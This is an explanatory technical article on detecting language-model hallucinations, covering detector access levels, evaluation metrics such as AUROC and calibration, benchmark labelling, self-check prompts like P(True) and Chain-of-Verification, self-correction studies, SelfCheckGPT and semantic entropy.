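# Detecting hallucinations by asking a language model to judge its own or another model's answers

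## What is a hallucination detector, and what can it see?

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the source the model was working from. A hallucination detector takes a model's answer and estimates how likely it is to contain a hallucination. Some detectors read the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. Others need only text. They show the question and the answer to a language model and ask whether the answer is correct. These text-only checks matter mainly because many of the most capable models run behind commercial interfaces that hide their internal states. The model that wrote the answer is called the target model, and the model that evaluates it is called the judge. When a model judges its own answer, the check is a self-check. When a different model judges the answer, or answers the same question for comparison, the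 check is cross-model verification.

### False statements and unsupported statements

Papers define hallucination differently, and the most important distinction for a detector is between false statements and unsupported ones. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, illustrates a false statement with a model that answers 2020 when asked when Joe Biden became US president. Biden was elected that year but took office in January 2021. For an unsupported statement, suppose that a news article reports a bridge's closure without giving a cause, and a model's summary adds that flood damage was the reason. The summary is unfaithful to the article even if flood damage was the reason.

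Papers usually call these failures factual hallucinations and faithfulness hallucinations. Many also divide unfaithful statements into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which nobody can verify from the source. Extrinsic statements, such as the one about flood damage, can still be true.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines both criteria for a question that comes with a reference answer R. It treats the model's answer as a set of separate claims. Under the faithfulness criterion, the answer is a hallucination if at least one claim c does not follow from R (R ⊭ c). Under the factual criterion, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts R (R ⊨ ¬c), or if at least one specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false. The verdicts are the same for a correct answer with nothing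 added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and an answer that contradicts R. They differ for a correct answer with a true detail that R lacks. If R is "Canberra" and the model writes "Canberra, where parliament has met since 1927", the answer is a hallucination under the faithfulness criterion but not under the factual one.

Some definitions also depend on how the model presents or reaches its answer. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact, so a wrong guess is an ordinary error if the model expresses doubt about it. Li and colleagues count even a true statement as a hallucination if it is true by luck, because the model reached it through bad reasoning or with no basis in its training data. A judge that reads only a short correct answer can't tell whether it was true by luck.

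### Three levels of access

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, producing intermediate values called activations across its many layers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors, sorts detection methods by how much of this information they need.

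Black-box methods use only text. They can ask the target model to state its confidence (verbalised confidence), or sample several answers to the same question and measure how far they agree (sample consistency). Grey-box methods also use token probabilities. One such measure is perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the words it generated. Another, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the word "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. White-box methods use the model's internal activations or attention maps, often by training a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish activations for correct answers from those for hallucinated ones.

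Not everyone uses "black-box" this strictly. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, call their detectors black-box although most of them depend on log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces return along with the text. In the stricter scheme those detectors are grey-box. The looser usage made sense when an ordinary paying customer could count on getting these numbers, and that is less and less the case:

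- Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to request log-probabilities for 1 to 20 alternatives at each token. But J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this is the intended behaviour for the 3.X models.
- According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model returns log-probabilities only with its reasoning effort set to "none"; at any other setting the request fails. When Pawar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for five candidates per token, they got one. Guidance from OpenAI on newer models lists no "none" setting for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so if the GPT-5.4 rule still applies, these models return no token probabilities at all.
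- Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. It ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the corresponding field empty.

A method that its inventors call black-box may therefore be unusable on a current commercial model. But this restriction applies only to the target model, so a developer whose target is closed can give the target's output to an open-weight judge (a model anyone can download and run) and use the judge's probabilities instead.

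### Judging an answer and comparing answers

A closed-book judge sees only the question and the answer, and relies on what it learned in training. A judge with evidence also receives a text, such as a source document or search results, and decides whether that text supports the answer. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used a simple version of judging with evidence in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*. They gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash a news article and a summary of it, and asked each model for a reason and for the exact words in the summary that the article did not support, or "none". They counted any reply other than "none" as a hallucination verdict.

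A closed-book judge has no source to compare an answer against, so it can only assess whether the answer is true, and it fails when it does not know the fact. A judge given evidence depends more on careful reading, and its verdict on truth is only as reliable as that evidence. For example, a judge given an outdated article will pass an outdated answer.

A detector can also compare several answers to the same question, from the target model or from several models, and treat disagreement as a warning. No model has to judge whether an answer is correct. This should work because a model's answers tend to vary more when it has not learned the relevant fact. However, agreement is only indirect evidence that an answer is true, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

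### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each answer a risk score, and the operator flags every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

An operator can't work out how far to trust a flag from the judge's detection and false-alarm rates alone, because that also depends on how common hallucinations are. If 5% of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, a judge that catches 80% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 20% of the correct ones will flag 40 hallucinated answers and 190 correct ones, so only about 17% of its flags will be right.

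| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged answers are hallucinated, or about 17%. Correct answers outnumber hallucinated ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate on correct answers produces more false flags than a good catch rate produces true ones. The judge is still of some use, because only 1.3% of the answers it passes are hallucinated, compared with 5% of all answers.

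This problem tends to be less visible in benchmarks because hallucinations are much more common in them. The rates were 18.4% in SummEval and 51.9% in QAGS-C, the two sets of news summaries that Atasoy and colleagues used. A judge with the same error rates would be right in about 47% of its flags on SummEval and 81% on QAGS-C. An operator with few hallucinations and few human reviewers needs a much stricter threshold, which is why Pawar and colleagues report how much their detectors catch at false positive rates held between 1% and 15%. Suppose that a stricter threshold flagged 1% of the correct answers in the example and still caught 40% of the hallucinated ones. It would flag 20 hallucinated answers and 9 or 10 correct ones, so about two thirds of the flags would be right, but it would miss 30 hallucinations instead of 10.

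To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC. It equals the chance that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC does not change with the share of answers that are hallucinated, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it does not show how often a flag is right in practice. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of several published detectors, therefore also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on how common hallucinations are. Precision is the share of flags that are right (17% in the example), and recall is another name for the true positive rate.

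Some judges return only a verdict, with no score to rank answers by. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for these judges. The judge in the example is right on 800 of 1,000 answers, but a judge that never flags anything is right on 950. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hallucinated answers caught and the share of correct answers passed, which gives 80% for the first judge and 50% for the second. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses it because its test classes are unequal in size. *BenHalluEval* (2026), a Bengali benchmark, points out that testing only on hallucinated answers has the opposite weakness, because a model that flags every answer gets a perfect score. The benchmark therefore averages the error rates on correct and on hallucinated answers, which equals 100% minus balanced accuracy.

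Calibration is separate from ranking. A risk score is calibrated if, among the answers with a score of 0.3, about 30% really are hallucinated. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its actual share of hallucinations, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A detector can do very well on ranking and very badly on calibration, or the reverse. If a judge gives every hallucinated answer a risk of 0.9 and every correct answer 0.8, its AUROC is 1, but at a 5% rate of hallucination its calibration error is 0.765. If it gives every answer a risk of 0.05, its calibration is perfect at that rate, but its AUROC is 0.5. Bad calibration is a problem for somebody who reads the score as a probability, but not for somebody who only wants to review the hundred riskiest answers.

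### Where benchmarks get their labels

Computing any of these figures requires knowing which answers are hallucinated. Benchmark makers determine this in several ways, none of them fully reliable.

Human annotation is the usual standard, and annotators can agree fairly well. Valjakka and colleagues had one annotator label 900 answers for factual correctness and a second independently label 300 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.81. But people also overlook errors, and the label depends on how their votes are combined. A summary in SummEval counts as free of hallucination only if all three experts gave it the top score for consistency, whereas in QAGS-C two of three experts are enough for each sentence.

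Atasoy and colleagues rechecked cases where at least one of their two models disagreed with the original label. Where the models agreed with each other but not with the label, human adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. This suggests that a fair number of the labels were wrong, though probably fewer than the percentages imply, because the adjudicators were two of the paper's authors and saw the models' reasons and quoted passages before deciding. Nobody rechecked the cases where both models agreed with the label, so mistakes shared by the models and the label were not corrected.

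A cheaper method is to insert errors into correct text. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, chose it for their benchmark HaluCheck because natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to annotate. They had language models alter chosen passages in Wikipedia text and factual answers, for instance by changing a date or crediting one person with another's actions, so the position of each error is known exactly. But no model produced these errors while trying to answer a question, so the test can't show whether a model recognises its own mistakes. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore calls for natural errors and human-verified test labels, though it acknowledges that such labels are slow and expensive to obtain.

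The third method automatically compares the target model's answer with a reference answer. Older work often used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and marked answers with little overlap as hallucinated. In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people checked 200 answers, including many on which ROUGE and a labelling model disagreed. ROUGE caught 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers it marked as wrong were wrong. The model also caught 96%, and 74% of the answers it marked as wrong were wrong. Long answers overlap little with short references even when they are correct, so a detector that only reacts to length can score well against ROUGE labels. On one dataset, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the model's labels.

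A model that compares answers with references labels them better than word counting does, but its accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. Valjakka and colleagues had seven models label answers under two prompts, one with the faithfulness criterion and one with the factual criterion, and compared the results with human labels. On answers by the small model Mistral-7B, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.02 under the faithfulness prompt, and all 144 of its errors were correct answers marked as hallucinations. Its kappa was 0.62 under the factual prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. A capable labeller therefore does not necessarily interpret an ambiguous instruction as the benchmark's makers intended. Many of the false positives were answers with extra details, like the Canberra example. In a follow-up test, removing those details cut the false positive rate from 53% to 23%.

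Labels written by a language model are now common. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every response using the reference answers. When the detector being tested is also a prompted model, a further risk is that it shares some of the labeller's mistakes, which the benchmark will then score as correct.

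## How is a model asked to check its own answer?

Self-checks differ in what they show the model and in what they ask it to write, which may be one word, a number or a series of answers to new questions. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) includes a wrong answer that can illustrate these differences. ChatGPT was asked to name politicians born in New York City, and its list began with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. Only Trump was born there; Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston. Both held office in New York, so the mistake is easy to make.

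### A yes-or-no question

The simplest self-check is to show a model the question and its own answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. For the list above, the likely reply is "yes". Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether the claim was right or wrong. A "no" wouldn't help much either, because it doesn't show which names are wrong.

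*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% of them right. The researchers then showed it each question with its own answer and asked it to judge the answer Y or N. It replied Y to 98% of its right answers, but also to 68% of its wrong ones. It therefore caught about a third of its errors, and on these figures about 84% of its N verdicts were right. Keeping only the answers marked Y would still give a user a modest gain, lowering the error rate from 24.5% to about 18%.

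The bias towards Y varies with the answer being checked. When Kumaran and colleagues substituted wrong answers that Gemma had not written, Gemma caught more of them than of its own and was less biased towards Y, especially if the substitute was implausible. A model has trouble catching its own mistakes partly because they are the wrong answers it already rated most probable.

### P(True)

P(True) uses the probability a model assigns to its verdict, because a "yes" alone doesn't show whether the model is nearly certain or close to undecided. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a prompt that gives the question, labels the answer "Proposed Answer", offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". The model doesn't have to write anything, since the method uses only the probabilities of the two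 options.

A model's vocabulary often has several tokens for the same word, such as "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, therefore adds up the variants. If p(T) is the total probability of all the tokens for "true", and p(F) is the total for "false", then

P(True) = p(T) / (p(T) + p(F))

Suppose after the New York list the model assigns a probability of 0.54 to tokens for "true", 0.06 to tokens for "false" and the remaining 0.40 to unrelated tokens. P(True) is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9, which gives the list a risk score of 0.1. A yes-or-no check would pass the list. But if correct lists typically get a P(True) of 0.97, this list ranks as riskier, and an operator who reviews the riskiest answers first may reach it.

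Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was badly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, with typical scores close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than ranking. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer programs. Their larger models generally judged better than the smaller ones.

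If a commercial model's provider doesn't make token probabilities available, an operator could approximate P(True) by asking the yes-or-no question many times with random sampling and calculating the share of yes replies, but would have to pay for every call.

### Verbalised confidence

The usual text-only substitute is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues use a second request to ask the target model for its confidence in the answer on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0, and take 1 minus that number as the risk score. Because models do not always reply in the requested format, a program looks for a number next to a word such as "confidence" or "certainty", and otherwise takes the last number that stands alone in the reply. It converts percentages and ten-point scales, limits the result to the range from 0 to 1, and assigns 0.5 if it finds no number.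 If the only number in a reply were the year in a remark about Clinton's birth in 1947, these rules would apparently record a confidence of 1.

A more common problem is that the numbers barely vary. If the model writes "95%" for the New York list, the risk score is 0.05. It may well write "95%" for a correct list too, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

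Larger models can do better. Gemma's stated confidence predicted whether its trivia answers were right almost as well as the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens did (an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.76), and it was better calibrated (a calibration error of 0.13 against 0.20). Other comparisons favour token probabilities more clearly. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.700, while a score computed from token probabilities in a single answer averaged 0.875 on PopQA and 0.764 on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions.

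The weakness matters most when an operator can tolerate few false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models as judges of unsafe and hallucinated text, with the false positive rate held at 1%. Using verbalised confidence, the judges caught an average of 10% of such text when they answered directly and 15.5% when they reasoned first. Scores based on the probability of the verdict token did better at such strict thresholds.

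### Chain-of-Verification

The three prompts so far all show the model its answer and ask for an opinion of it. Chain-of-Verification, the method of Dhuliawala and colleagues, asks about the facts with the answer out of sight. It has four steps, all carried out by the same model:

1. The model drafts an answer, here the list of politicians.
2. It reads the question and the draft, and writes questions that test the facts in the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
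3. It answers these questions. In the example it replied Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It revises the draft in the light of the new answers. The final list kept Trump and dropped the other two.

The model evidently had the knowledge it needed from the start. On similar list questions, only about 17% of the names Llama 65B listed were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate verification questions correctly. This is probably because a request for a list brings up names associated with both politics and New York, while a question about one person's birthplace brings up the birthplace.

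The method works much worse if the model can see the draft while it answers. A language model continues the text it is given, so a draft that lists Clinton among New Yorkers makes the model more likely to answer "New York" when asked where Clinton was born. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by varying step 3. In the joint version, the model plans and answers the questions in one prompt that includes the draft. In the two-step version, it answers them together in a prompt without the draft. In the factored version, each question has its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. The factor+revise version adds another prompt for each question, in which the model checks whether the new answer contradicts the draft.

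| Version | Easier lists: share of names correct | Harder lists: share of names correct | Biographies: score for supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Every version that hides the draft beats the joint version. On the harder lists, the factored version also scored higher with open questions (0.22) than with yes-or-no questions (0.19), which contain the claim and so encourage the model to agree.

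On the easier lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. The paper calls this loss relatively small, although it is more than a third of the correct names. The number of calls grows with the number of claims. With factor+revise, three names take nine calls: a draft, a plan, three answers, three comparisons and a revision. An operator who only wants to detect errors can stop after the comparisons, which show which claims the model contradicted.

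None of these steps gives the model new knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification can therefore confirm wrong answers, particularly in specialised fields such as engineering. For example, a model that had learned that Clinton was born in New York would repeat the error even with the draft hidden.

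### When is a second pass worth paying for?

P(True) requires token probabilities and a second pass through the model. But an operator who can get token probabilities can already use the probability the model assigned to its answer in the first pass. Phalod tested whether P(True) beats that signal, using five open-weight models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions.

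Phalod took the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token as the model's answer, rather than having the model write one. The first baseline, LL-AVG, converts these averages into probabilities across the options and uses the highest probability as the confidence score. The second, LL-SUM, does the same with total log-probabilities. Phalod then applied P(True) to the answer that LL-AVG had picked. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

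| Model | ARC: LL-AVG | ARC: LL-SUM | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: LL-AVG | TruthfulQA: LL-SUM | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

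P(True) can separate right answers from wrong ones much better than LL-AVG, but it can also do worse. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, it raised the AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. An operator who accepted a 10% error rate among the answers kept could keep 46% of all answers with P(True), but fewer than 1% with LL-AVG. For TinyLlama on TruthfulQA, the AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which is worse than guessing, because the model tended to give its wrong answers a higher P(True) than its right ones. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the DeepSeek model is slightly larger than Qwen-7B but had an AUROC below 0.5 with P(True) on both tests.

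P(True) loses much of its advantage when compared with LL-SUM. LL-SUM beat P(True) for all five models on TruthfulQA. On ARC-Challenge, P(True) ranked answers better for Phi-2 and both Qwen models, but that did not always mean fewer errors. Among the 80% of Qwen-7B's answers with the highest confidence, 27.1% were wrong with P(True) and 23.5% with LL-SUM. LL-SUM picks its own answers, so some of its advantage may come from picking better ones. An operator would still prefer LL-SUM, since it gave fewer errors with half as many passes.

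The large gain on ARC-Challenge also calls for some caution, because LL-AVG was close to guessing there and so was easy to beat. The models also only scored options, so P(True) may partly have been detecting bad choices that were caused by the scoring rule and that the models would not have made if they had written their own answers.

A self-check's AUROC is therefore weak evidence of its value unless it is compared with the AUROC of log-probabilities, which are available without a self-check. Log-probabilities also seem to work outside multiple-choice tests, since they reached an AUROC of 0.76 for Gemma on open trivia questions. But among Gemma's wrong answers, they did not predict which ones the yes-or-no check would catch (AUROC 0.481), so a detector that combined the two might catch errors that either would miss alone.

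### How wording changes what the judge catches

Phalod also tried a second P(True) prompt that differed only in its opening sentence, which presented the task as an audit. On ARC-Challenge, the new prompt changed no model's AUROC by more than 0.026. On TruthfulQA, it raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, from clearly below LL-AVG to slightly above it.

Telling the judge what kinds of error to look for can have a much larger effect. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took step-by-step explanations that GPT-4V had written for moral judgments about situations shown in images, and removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. They then asked a judge to find the flaws. The judge had not written the explanations, so this was not a self-check, but a self-check prompt can also either name the kinds of error or leave them out.

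When the judge was asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, it caught 31% of the omitted steps and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations. With a second prompt that defined the three kinds of error, it caught 79% of the omitted steps and still wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations. It also caught 99% of the invented details, up from 82%. With a third prompt to check for missing premises in particular, it caught 90% of the omitted steps, but it wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations and caught only 80% of the invented details.

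The result for the second prompt probably somewhat overstates the judge's performance, because Park and colleagues kept an altered explanation only if a model screening for these same kinds of error confirmed that the intended one was present. Still, the contrast between kinds of error makes sense, since an invented detail gives the judge a phrase to check and an omission does not. Asking again does not solve this. In a separate test with five calls for each explanation, the judge detected only 42% of the omissions in at least one call.

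An operator who knows which errors to expect should name them in the prompt, then measure how often the model flags correct answers as wrong. Without that knowledge, the operator has to ask a generic question, which may miss most errors of an unexpected kind.

### Detecting an error and repairing it

Much of the scepticism about self-checks comes from research on self-correction, where the model must also produce a better answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 answer questions, review their answers and answer again, with no outside information. After two rounds, every model scored lower than at the start on every test. GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

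Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. This raised GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions to 89.7%, because the model could no longer revise answers that were already correct. They concluded that the underlying problem was that language models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct.

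That was a fair reading for the models of 2023, but a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that a model can't detect errors. Accuracy after revision equals accuracy before it, plus the share of answers the model corrects, minus the share it changes from right to wrong. A model may detect that an answer is wrong but be unable to correct it. It then fails at self-correction but can still work as a detector, which only has to flag the error.

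Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer trivia questions, mark each answer as correct (Y) or incorrect (N), and then answer again. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had marked N and 27% of the wrong answers it had marked Y. Only about 28% to 40% of these changes led to a right answer, whatever the verdict, so Gemma could flag many errors it could not repair. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma's stated confidence and token probabilities did not help predict which repairs would succeed.

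*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) also measured error detection and error correction separately. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model detected only 10%, yet both corrected errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper proposes that a stronger model makes fewer easy mistakes, so the ones that remain are harder to fix.

Recent models do gain from revision on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five of them, including Gemini 3 Pro. The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability problems, where the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check by substituting the values. Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers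 from right to wrong.

Factual questions offer no such check, and a gain in accuracy on them can be misleading. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%. But according to figures from Stav and colleagues, the model abandoned 77% of its right answers and corrected only 12% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose because the model started with eight times as many wrong answers as right ones. A detector that treated every change of answer as a warning would have flagged most of the initially right answers.

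Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often re-check themselves without being asked. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the working that came after the first candidate answer. Most of this reflection confirmed that answer, and usually less than 2% of it changed a wrong answer to a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on difficult ones. Built-in re-checking therefore seems to correct few final answers, though this doesn't show how well the same models would judge an answer in a separate prompt.

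*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because nothing prompts them to use it. The experiment placed the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time with the error in the user's message and 28% of the time with the error in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

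Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, because words that signal a correction are almost absent from ordinary fine-tuning examples but frequent in text generated by reasoning models. The blind spot is a reason to put the answer being checked in the user's message as new text, as the P(True) prompt does, but this only partly solves the problem. When Tsui did this with errors that models had made on their own, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had previously left uncorrected.

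Training can improve self-assessment more directly. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models decide before answering whether they could solve a problem or should pass it to a stronger system. Prompting alone gave unreliable decisions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions raised Qwen3-4B's macro F1, which weights both decisions equally, from 0.51 to 0.80 on mathematics, without reducing its ability to solve the problems. The lowest token probability in one generated answer again came close, reaching 0.76 without training, but the model had to write the answer first.

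## How does comparing several answers from one model expose errors?

Sample consistency methods compare several of a model's answers to the same question instead of asking the model whether an answer is correct. They assume that a model will repeat a fact it has learned but give different answers when it guesses.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the premise with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a language model assigns most of the probability to "footballer", because Messi probably appears many times in its training data. After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions. Models normally choose each token at random according to these probabilities, so ten continuations about Messi will mostly agree and ten about John Smith will not. When a setting called temperature is 0, the model always chooses the most probable token,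 and higher values make it choose less probable ones more often.

Comparing several answers from one model exposes only errors that vary between answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call these errors confabulations. They are wrong and arbitrary answers, which change with details that should not matter, such as the random seed. In one example, a model sometimes correctly names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names it as KRAS G12D. But a model that has learned a common misconception from its training data will repeat it every time.

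The premise can also fail when a question has several right answers, because a model can give different answers without being wrong. For example, Pawar and colleagues used a question about the size of a criminal jury. A model can correctly reply 6, 7, 12 or 15, since jurisdictions have different rules.

### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT is an early form of the idea that needs only text, and many later papers use it as a baseline. It works in four steps:

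1. The target model writes the response under test at temperature 0.
2. The same model answers the same prompt N more times at temperature 1. Manakul and colleagues used N = 20.
3. For each sentence in the response and each sample, a judge reads the sample as context and replies Yes or No to the question of whether it supports the sentence.
4. A program turns each Yes into 0, each No into 1 and any other reply into 0.5. The average over the N samples is the sentence's risk score, and the average over all sentences is the passage's score.

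Suppose a biography contains the sentence "She was born in Leeds". If 5 of the 20 samples support it, 14 do not, and the judge gives an unusable reply for the remaining one, the sentence's score is (14 + 0.5) / 20 = 0.725. The judge uses the target model's own output as evidence, so it has to read well but does not have to know where the woman was born.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style biographies written by GPT-3. Annotators rated 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences entirely wrong, 33.1% partly wrong and 27.0% accurate. The table compares the prompted version with four ways of comparing a sentence with the samples that need less computation, and with GPT-3's token probabilities. The first column of figures is the area under the precision-recall curve for finding sentences that were at least partly wrong. Random scores would get 73.0, the percentage of such sentences.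 The second column is the correlation with human scores for whole passages, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Basis of the score | Finding wrong sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A language model's Yes or No | 93.4 | 78.3 |
| NLI | A small classifier trained to recognise contradictions | 92.5 | 74.1 |
| Unigram | How rarely the sentence's rarest word occurs in the samples | 85.6 | 64.7 |
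| Question answering | Multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answered from the samples | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| BERTScore | Similarity to the closest sentence in each sample | 82.0 | 58.2 |
| Token probabilities | The least probable token in the sentence | 87.5 | 57.8 |

The prompted version did best, but the small classifier came within one point of it at finding wrong sentences. Manakul and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be the most practical choice, since the prompted version needs a separate judgment for every pair of sentence and sample. The prompted version had a clearer lead on the harder task of finding entirely wrong sentences in biographies that were not wholly invented, scoring 53.2 against 45.2 for the classifier and 29.7 for random scores. The three versions that need the least computing found fewer wrong sentences than a single token probability from GPT-3.

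More samples helped, but with diminishing returns. The word-counting version needed the most samples before its performance levelled off. The prompted version's correlation with human scores was 76.5 with four samples and 78.3 with twenty. ChatGPT was the judge in both of these runs, so the method's best-known result is not a pure self-check. When GPT-3 judged its own text with four samples, the correlation was 73.1. A smaller GPT-3 model and LLaMA could not do the comparison effectively.

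These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Almost three quarters of GPT-3's sentences were at least partly wrong, and many of the biographies were entirely made up. Repeated samples are most likely to contradict each other when the content is invented like this. A current model makes fewer errors of this kind, so a test on its answers is harder.

### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which instead scores each question by how widely the model's answers vary in meaning. The operator samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do.

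Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers, and 0.33 if the first two count as one.

The original version adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues also give a version for models that return only text, which uses the share of samples in each group. If n_k of the N samples fall into group k, then

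SE = −Σ p_k ln p_k, where p_k = n_k / N

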